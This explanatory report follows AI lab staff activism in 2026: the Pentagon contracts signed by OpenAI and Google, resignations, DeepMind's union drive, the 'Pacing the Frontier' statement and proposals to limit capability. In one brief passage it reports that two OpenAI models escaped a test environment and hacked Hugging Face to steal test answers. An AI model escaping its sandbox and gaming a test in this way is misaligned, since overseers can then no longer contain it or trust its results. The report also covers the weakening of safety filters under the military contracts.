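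Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned that nobody can interpret a contract from excerpts, because later clauses often weaken earlier ones. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. But Tillipman noted that government contractors usually have no such right, and that OpenAI would have had to negotiate one specially. She also asked which clause would prevail if OpenAI's safety filters blocked a lawful request.

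The amendment gave OpenAI a better argument against surveillance that uses bought data, but no assurance that a court would accept it. The amendment added nothing about weapons. To limit their use, OpenAI relied on its models running in the cloud rather than on the weapons themselves, which makes it harder to build a fully autonomous drone but does not stop a model from helping to choose targets.

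### Whether staff or customers moved OpenAI

The backlash almost certainly caused the amendment. OpenAI had called its original terms stronger than those in any previous agreement for classified AI, and it had no other obvious reason to reopen them after one weekend. The employees' influence is harder to separate from the customers'.

Customers could hurt OpenAI's revenue immediately, and the App Store ranking made their departure public. But most of them objected to the deal as a whole, so a clause about commercially acquired data might not win them back. Employees were more likely to ask for that kind of change. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered", particularly about legal surveillance using AI. Altman also gave his explanation to staff before he published it.

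Most likely, customers made the problem urgent, and employees and outside experts determined which clause OpenAI tried to fix. No one involved has described the decision in enough detail to confirm this.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, announced her resignation on 7 March. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She left after the amendment, so her resignation cannot have caused it, but it showed that the new clauses had not satisfied every critic inside the company. OpenAI announced no further concession in response.

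The Pentagon also had a reason to give way to OpenAI, because it had just lost Anthropic and needed a replacement. According to The Atlantic, the talks with Anthropic had collapsed partly because officials wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk data about Americans. If so, three days later the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limit on a use it had refused to give up for Anthropic. Either officials cared more about defeating Anthropic than about the data, or they thought OpenAI's wording still allowed enough of the analysis they wanted.

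Contract papers released in September raised further doubts about the safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a clause requesting models with "minimal refusal rates", which would seldom turn down a military request. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause came from the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the language in an early draft, and the Pentagon said that no active contract contained it. The Pentagon had blacked out the text under the same heading in the papers for the classified deal of 27 February. Neither side has published the full contract, so OpenAI's employees and customers cannot check whether they obtained the protections that Altman announced.

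## 2025 to 2026: Google drops its weapons pledge and signs a classified contract

Two months after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified work on terms that appear even looser than OpenAI's. Hundreds of Google employees had asked the company to refuse. In 2018, employees had won a written promise that Google would not build AI for weapons, but the company withdrew that promise more than a year before signing the contract.

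### The 2025 AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the section of its AI Principles headed "Applications we will not pursue", which contained all four exclusions from 2018, including those on weapons and surveillance. Tiku and De Vynck noted in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list had still been online the previous Thursday.

Google replaced the pledge with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with several aims, including widely accepted principles of international law, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). Employees could previously point to a specific prohibition and argue that a project broke it. The new text commits Google only to a process, and Google decides how much oversight is appropriate.

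James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They said that the company consistently reviewed its policies and that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. They also cited global competition for leadership in AI, and Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) quotes their view that "democracies should lead in AI development".

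The first reason has some merit. The 2018 list excluded weapons by their "principal purpose", which made sense for a system built to do one job. Gemini writes text, analyses images and produces code. Its principal purpose is not to injure anyone, whatever an army does with it, so the old exclusion might not have stopped Google from selling it to the Pentagon. But that justifies rewriting the exclusion to cover general-purpose models, not deleting it. Competition with undemocratic countries is a reason to work with democratic armed forces, and the 2018 principles already allowed much of that work.

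Hassabis had said that Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind ruled out military or intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018 he and other senior staff publicly pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Yet after the 2025 revision he told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Turner in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He may have meant that the company's values were the same, but its published commitments had changed.

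The deletion angered many DeepMind engineers. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) traces the later union campaign to the deletion. Google did not restore the list.

### Turner's campaign

The next dispute began in early 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "any lawful use" terms for classified work. Gemini already ran on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had first tried to end Google's immigration contracts, set out to stop the company from signing.

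Turner believed that a hundred ordinary research engineers could resign without changing the mind of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration, and Turner assumed that its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes. But a frontier lab depends on a few people it can hardly replace, so he looked for one who might object.

Turner chose Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who was one of Google's first 30 or so employees and helped lead the Gemini project. Dean had called the killing of Alex Pretti "absolutely shameful" and had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai he would leave if Google accepted a contract without limits. Turner preferred one powerful objector to a group because managers could split a group by offering some members large bonuses to stay. The plan's weakness was that it depended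 entirely on Dean, over whom Turner had no leverage.

On 26 February Turner posted a message supporting Anthropic in an internal DeepMind channel. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he used the reactions to find potential signers for a petition to Dean. He says about 250 people signed within a day or two. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* says over 100, which may be an earlier count. The signers asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed their red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract after internal backlash*.

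Dean wrote publicly that mass surveillance violated the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits searches. In March he signed the employees' court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner says he asked Dean to sign it, and believes the brief made the Pentagon more hesitant about Google. The brief reportedly added to some officials' doubts, but they already distrusted Google because of Project Maven. Any hesitation it caused did not last beyond April.

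Turner wanted Dean to have a specific alternative to offer, so he took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. Its main provisions were:

- contract terms that banned autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence;
- audits designed to respect military secrecy;
- a seven-member review body chosen by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google's cloud division and no power to delay a deal by more than ten days;
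- a yearly report telling all AI staff whenever executives had overruled the review body.

The review body could only advise, but executives could not ignore or dissolve it in secret. Turner was trying to prevent a repeat of what happened to the 2018 list.

Turner took the proposal to a lunch with Dean on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body, and Turner has kept the rest of their conversation private. On 1 April he sent the document to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. More junior staff reviewed it and seemed enthusiastic, but Turner says he never received an answer from their managers and does not know why.

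The account of these private dealings relies on Turner's word, but his description of the company's attitude has some support. An unnamed DeepMind researcher, who could be Turner, told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who also opposed Nimbus, independently said that the main response to staff concerns was to encourage people to trust the leadership to sign good contracts, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

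Turner's judgement of Dean is more speculative. He thinks Dean could have stopped the contract, and he infers from its lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. But Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, as it had rejected Anthropic's. He wanted Google to walk away if that happened, so adopting his proposal would probably have meant losing the contract. His theory that one irreplaceable person could stop the contract remains untested.

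### The staff letter of 27 April

On Monday 27 April, employees sent Pichai an open letter asking him to refuse all classified military AI work. More than 580 had signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, and about a third stayed anonymous, according to The Next Web. The total soon passed 600 and eventually reached about a thousand, still only roughly one in 200 of Alphabet's employees.

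Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google cannot see what users ask its models to do. The signers' main argument was that harmful uses could therefore occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) also quotes their concern that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes.

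This demand was much broader than the one in the petition to Dean. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product cannot reliably enforce a narrower limit, so only a complete refusal offers sure protection. But it would also rule out harmless classified work, such as defending networks or translating documents. Turner thought the letter set the wrong limit, but he signed it because he preferred that limit to none.

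Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The two sides had probably settled the terms before Pichai received the letter, so the employees who signed it had little chance of changing them. Employees who had lobbied since February had more time, but they did not know how far the negotiations had progressed.

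Management did not tell staff that it had signed the contract. In an internal newsletter that Monday, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, supported a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI but did not mention a deal. Employees learned about it from news stories they shared in group chats.

### What Google agreed to

Google has not published the contract, an amendment to an existing agreement worth up to $200 million. The Information first reported the wording, which Reuters could not verify. People familiar with the terms described similar language to the Financial Times, and a source confirmed the "all lawful use" agreement to Axios for Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). On the evidence available, Google accepted fewer limits than OpenAI had:

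| Subject | OpenAI, after its March amendment | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional use, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
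| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Power to stop a lawful use | No clause published | No right to control or veto the government's decisions |

The two words "should not" greatly weaken Google's limits. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had welcomed OpenAI's amendment, said the words impose "no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". Officials could use Gemini for legal mass surveillance without breaking the contract, even though Google had discouraged it. The requirement of "appropriate human oversight" is also vague. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, said it did not necessarily put a person between identifying a target and ordering an attack, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

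The clause on safety filters may matter more in practice. Gemini can refuse requests even on a network that Google cannot monitor, so its built-in refusals could limit some uses that the contract permits. Bullock thinks Google would have to remove any safeguard that prevented the Pentagon from doing something lawful. OpenAI says it has kept control of its safeguards, though it has not published its full contract.

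Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, called the limits in Google's contract "meaningless weasel words". The limits could still embarrass the Pentagon if journalists discovered that it was doing something both sides had said it should not do, but secrecy makes such a discovery unlikely.

A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that current models were too large and slow to run on a drone. He worried more about the precedent, because once companies accept "any lawful use" terms, they will find it harder to negotiate limits on more capable systems.

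### Google's defence of the contract

The day after the signing, Walker told staff in a memo that Google had "proudly worked" with defence departments since its earliest days. He argued that democracies would benefit from responsible technology if the company stayed engaged with governments. He agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but he did not claim that Google could prevent such uses.

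Walker also described ordinary reasons a government might need secrecy. Google's earlier classified work included cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. This is a good reply to the demand that Google refuse all classified work, but a less persuasive defence of this contract, because Google could have accepted those uses and excluded others.

He also pointed out that governments could already run freely available AI models on their own computers. A company that releases such a model cannot inspect what an army does with it, so a refusal by Google would not keep AI out of classified networks. But the Pentagon presumably wanted Gemini because it offered something those models did not. If so, Google had more bargaining power than Walker's argument implies.

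A Google spokesperson said the company was providing access to its existing models through an API, a connection that lets other software use them, and was not building special models for the Pentagon. Google made a similar distinction in 2019, when it let Project Maven's next contractor use its ordinary cloud servers. Providing only existing products keeps Google's engineers from working on particular military projects, but it does not limit what the Pentagon can do with a model as capable as Gemini.

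The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google as saying it is "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of suppliers. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could get a powerful model whether or not Google signed.

### Why the result differed from 2018

Layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists had left Google's employees in a weaker position than the Maven protesters. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had also announced so little about the new contract that some employees did not know about it or the letter opposing it.

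These explanations fit Google as a whole better than DeepMind. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections with 4,500 signatures, more than four times as many as the military letter had, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Google's staff could evidently still organise in large numbers over their own jobs. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), DeepMind had not had layoffs in years and competitors were eager to hire its researchers. Fear of unemployment therefore does not explain why so few of them threatened to leave.

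Refusing in 2026 would also have cost Google more than leaving Maven did. Maven was worth $15 million to Google, while the agreement it extended in April was worth up to $200 million and could lead to much more. That same month, the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone.

Refusing might also have brought punishment. By April the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts had not made a final ruling on whether it could. Google had a large cloud business to protect. It could not have postponed the decision indefinitely, because Hegseth's January order gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into their contracts. No Google executive has publicly said that fear of the same treatment influenced the decision, though an executive with that fear would have good reason not to admit it.

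That threat may have made Google afraid to insist on limits, but the company had been moving towards this kind of contract for years. It joined the Pentagon's main cloud programme in 2022, dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 and supplied Gemini to GenAI.mil that December.

The lack of a strong public reaction probably helped Google as well. OpenAI renegotiated part of its deal after customers publicly left the company, while Google's deal attracted much less attention. One DeepMind researcher thought Google hoped people had moved on and would treat such contracts as normal. Google's employees lacked the outside pressure that had made the Maven protest so damaging.

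### The drone contest Google left

Google did withdraw from one military project that winter, a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software that would let commanders direct drone swarms by voice. It pulled out on 11 February, after the Pentagon had selected its proposal. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

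Google officially told the Pentagon that it lacked resources, and a spokesperson later said that the company preferred to focus on projects where its models worked best. The ethics review may still have been decisive, since a company that wants more military contracts would rather not tell the customer about moral objections. But the records show only that the review came before the withdrawal. They also show that several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, so the signers of the April letter did not speak for everyone at Google.

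Google's withdrawal from the contest suggests that it would still refuse some military work. Later stages involved sharing information about targets and controlling drones from "launch to termination", so the software would have been close to a weapon. On this project, Google was more cautious than Anthropic, the company its employees were urging it to imitate. Anthropic had applied to take part and considered its proposal compatible with its red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it.

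The withdrawal came two weeks before the petition to Dean, so the 2026 campaign did not cause it. The Maven protest may have contributed indirectly, because Google set up its system for reviewing AI projects after the protest. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI remained in the contest, so the Pentagon still had other companies to develop the technology.

An ethics review can stop a project like this because the reviewers know what the customer wants to build. Under the classified contract, though, the Pentagon can choose new uses for Gemini without asking Google to review each one. The Next Web concluded that the distinction between supplying general-purpose AI and building specific weapons might be meaningless on classified networks.

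### The resignations

After the signing, some opponents of the contract shifted to asking for more transparency and better oversight of military uses, while others left. Turner, who had declined an approach from OpenAI, resigned on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on the security of Android phones, also resigned that month over the contract, saying that management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*).

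Liguori stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's work for both the American and Israeli militaries. In a farewell letter, she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall. According to Steinhorn, the gagging clause she challenged had barred DeepMind's researchers for life from disparaging the company.

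These three are the best-known resignations over the contract, compared with about a dozen over Maven. More people may have left quietly for the same reason. Google has announced no change to the contract in response.

Dean left on 5 August, and Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. Turner praised Dean for honouring the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information connected his departure to the Pentagon. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Nolan reports that DeepMind was losing researchers because competitors were recruiting them aggressively, Gemini had fallen behind, people were exhausted, and some wanted shares in labs that were about to go public. Even if the contract influenced Dean, he left more than three months after Google signed it, when a threat to resign could no longer prevent the deal.

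### The union campaign at DeepMind

In May some of DeepMind's London staff moved to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would require management to negotiate with their representatives. Only existing union members voted, not DeepMind's staff as a whole (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The CWU was asking to represent about 1,000 people jointly with Unite, another British union.

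The organisers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI. They also asked it to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individual employees refuse work on moral grounds. The right to refuse would be the easiest of these for Google to grant, because it could reassign the work. Ending military use would require it to break or renegotiate contracts.

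Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). It offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service for workplace disputes, and said it valued direct dialogue with employees. The Communication Workers Union presents the talks as a historic first in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). By August the two sides disagreed about which employees the unions should represent.

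If talks fail, unions in Britain can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to recognise them. The government made recognition easier to win in April 2026, as it explains in *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Unions now need only a majority of the votes cast in a recognition ballot, whereas before they also needed the support of 40% of all the employees involved.

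As of 1 December, a vote among about 1,200 London staff was approaching, and the organisers hoped more than half would take part. Steinhorn, whose article is sympathetic to the campaign, reports that management seemed reluctant to oppose it too forcefully. But DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts its members work on.

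This is a serious obstacle, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holiday unless the employer agrees to more. DeepMind's employees could win the vote and still have no legal right to bargain over the Pentagon contract. They would have to persuade Google to discuss it voluntarily, perhaps by threatening to stop work. In May, the CWU had raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which employees would refuse to work on products such as Gemini. Liguori thinks Google could not withstand a strike because its models need continuous maintenance, but she said in December that the staff were not close to striking.

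## July to December 2026: Lab employees ask governments for the means to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, while DeepMind's London staff were seeking a union to change what Google sold, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about how fast AI was improving. They asked Washington for a way to slow AI development but asked nothing of their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement the same day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

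### A request for tools, not a pause

The signers' only request was that the US government back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over the work of developing AI. They did not specify the tools, but some explained what they had in mind. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted labs to disclose more about how they train models and use them internally, and countries to be able to verify that others were keeping an agreement.

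In July, the employees asked governments for the means to slow AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball and Leo Gao of OpenAI could both sign despite their different views on whether a slowdown was necessary. Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, did not know whether one ever would be but thought it negligent not to plan for one, while Gao believed that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

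Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording for making this possible. Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the wording understated the danger. The statement opens by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed", and Soares replied that engineers would not describe a bridge that way if experts disagreed about whether it would collapse. The request is also vague. It names no particular tool, so a government can more easily claim to have met it.

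### Who signed

The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's signers included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

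Support varied widely between companies. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, counted the names on the first evening and compared them with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About one in ten employees had signed at Anthropic, one in 30 at OpenAI and one in 50 at Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure may be too high, because the count seems to include signers from the rest of Google.

The July statement received 350 signatures from OpenAI, nearly four times the 93 that "We Will Not Be Divided", the February letter about military AI, received there in its first days. It received 199 from Google, about a third of the 573 for the February letter. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's management supported the July statement but had opposed what the February signers wanted. Many Google employees also work on products far from frontier AI, so the organisers may not have approached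 them.

Some people were wary of signing publicly, even though executives were on the list. Almost a quarter of the signers (267 of 1,134) were anonymous in a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day.

### Why they went to governments

The signers were mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the design and training of their successors. Each generation could then arrive faster than the last, leaving people less time to check whether it was safe. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test.

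A lab that slows down alone takes a large risk for a small gain in safety. If OpenAI stopped training for six months, its customers, investors and researchers could move to competitors, and one of those competitors might build the dangerous system anyway. Every lab might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each has reason to keep going unless it can trust the others to stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners betray each other although both would do better by staying silent.

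Governments can help with parts of the problem that companies cannot solve alone. They can check that everyone has slowed down, punish those who have not, and negotiate with other countries. They can also legally allow companies to coordinate, since rivals that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

A limit that applied to every lab would also keep competitors from taking over work that one company gives up, as happened after Google left Project Maven. But employees who ask their company to give up a contract can see within months whether they have succeeded, and a company that agrees loses revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse *Pacing the Frontier* without losing a customer or delaying a product.

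Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the appeal to government was an excuse: "It is their company. They could just stop." His criticism is fair to the chief executives and chief scientists on the list, who decide how fast their labs move, but less fair to an ordinary engineer, whose employer would carry on without them. If only the most cautious lab stopped, the least cautious ones would set the pace of development.

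Other critics suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep competitors out. Amodei's call for a slowdown that September met similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Because a leading company can gain from a slowdown that keeps it ahead, there is reason to let someone else write the rules, which is roughly what the signers had requested.

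### Did employees move their companies?

On one reading, more than a thousand employees pushed two leading labs into supporting a policy that could one day restrict them. OpenAI's change was striking because Altman had been a leading advocate of faster development. By the end of July he was saying the industry might have to pace itself to give society time to adapt.

The order of events suggests that managers already shared the employees' aim. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and it cited that work when it endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters on 29 July that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. He also described the Hugging Face breach as the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". That reaction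 explains his change of tone at least as well as the signatures do.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the signatories. On the day that Zhao signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". The Next Web named only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders already agreed with the signatories, as official supporters. Employee signatures apparently did not win Meta's endorsement.

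Employees may still have made it easier for executives to act on what they believed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. An executive who privately favours a slowdown is in a stronger position after learning that counterparts at rival labs do too. But the endorsement restricted nothing in July, and some of OpenAI's lobbying still conflicted with it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticised the company for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

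### From the statement to proposed limits

Schulman had also hoped labs would start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved, and in the autumn they did. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said he was leaving because his company and OpenAI were racing towards systems that might be impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but thought the company was trying its best.

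That weekend Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan in three steps:

- labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents coordination;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

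Anthropic committed immediately to working with the evaluators, without waiting for competitors. Altman promised in reply that OpenAI would do the same (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

This step has the clearest tie to the employees' statement, because Amodei borrowed the statement's title and linked to its website. But the two reasons he gave for changing his mind about speed were that AI had started to accelerate its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Coxon resigned only days before the essay appeared, and there is no evidence that his departure prompted it.

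In November Pachocki suggested measuring the limits by a model's loss in pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text, before it learns to follow instructions. Loss measures the model's errors, and it falls as the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, even though competitors could see from them where the company stood.

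Under his proposal, labs would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not train a model past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman broadened this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which said labs should limit how much more capable AI becomes than people, and show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

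Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because a limit that moves as confidence grows does not restrain a lab that decides for itself when to be confident. Outside evaluators could make that judgement more credible, but they would need the authority to tell a lab it was not ready.

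Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but said that as the basis for a limit it had three drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards models for doing tasks well. A lab could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models became much better at writing code or doing research, and it would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

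The connection to the July statement is looser here than in Amodei's first essay. Pachocki cited that essay when he proposed his measure, OpenAI's post relied on the measure, and Kaplan was answering Pachocki. The scientists and executives who developed these ideas, Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan, had all signed the statement, but they had the authority to publish such proposals without it.

### How Washington responded

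The Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would hold the United States back against China. On 8 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The signers wanted an international effort, rather than a pause by one country, because each country feared that the others would continue. Bessent's objection would still apply to any agreement that nobody could verify, so it is also an argument for developing the tools the signers asked for.

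The government later took some steps in that direction. During a state visit in September, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September, President Trump and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

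Embedded evaluators could eventually check whether a lab was keeping to a limit, and a hotline could help two governments that distrust each other. Neither measure lets anyone slow the whole industry, and the administration is not known to have started the international programme that the signers requested. There is also no evidence that their statement led to the Accord. Officials were already worried about models that could find and exploit security flaws, and Altman had been talking to the White House about pacing before the statement appeared.

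In Congress, Ted Lieu linked the statement to a proposed "kill switch" bill. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, including mandatory audits and a waiting period before a lab could use a new model to improve the next one. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

### Staff pressure and model releases in 2026

Nobody has documented a model release that staff pressure delayed or changed in 2026, or during the disputes over testing at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. Government action caused the best-known delays in 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

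OpenAI also paused some of its model training after the Hugging Face breach, which Altman said had forced the company to do so. OpenAI took the unreleased model involved out of ordinary research use, but said that it had never meant to release that model and that the breach involved no model planned for release.

Anthropic went further in November, when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The training delay will probably push back a release, but management announced it as voluntary, and no account attributes it to a staff campaign. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times Anthropic's 14 days. The gap fits the signers' argument that competition limits how much any lab will slow down by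 itself.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, but one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors would react if a delay made the company lose its lead.

Employees may influence these decisions before any dispute begins. Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asked them to tell this to the companies they had turned down. He said those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits did so. He has an obvious motive to describe Anthropic as an example to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, added that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job. Even so, a lab that loses researchers this way has a commercial reason to become more careful, and this influence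 would not show up in petitions.

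## Dismissals of protesting employees and what the law protects

The word "pacing" in the July statement came from Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, according to a letter described in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). About two months after the statement appeared, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two colleagues. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have also dismissed employees who organised protests or criticised their employer's work. The companies rarely admit that an employee's opinions contributed to the dismissal.

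### The record from 2019 to 2026

| Company and date | Who lost their jobs | What they had done | Company's reason | Legal claim and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, November and December 2019 | Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, then Kathryn Spiers | Organised colleagues, including against work for the border agency CBP; Spiers made a pop-up message about the right to organise | Breaches of data security; abuse of access to internal tools | Labour board complaint; settlements in 2021 and 2022 on undisclosed terms |
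| Amazon, April 2020 | Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa | Criticised the company's climate record and warehouse safety | Repeated breaches of internal policies | Labour board found merit in their claim; settlement with back pay in 2021 |
| Google, December 2020 | Timnit Gebru | Co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models and set conditions for staying when managers objected to it | Google says she resigned | None known |
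| Google, February 2021 | Margaret Mitchell | Criticised Gebru's treatment and searched her own work emails for evidence about it | Moving confidential files out of the company | None known |
| Google, March 2024 | A cloud engineer | Interrupted a speech by the head of Google's Israeli business | Interfering with a company event | None known |
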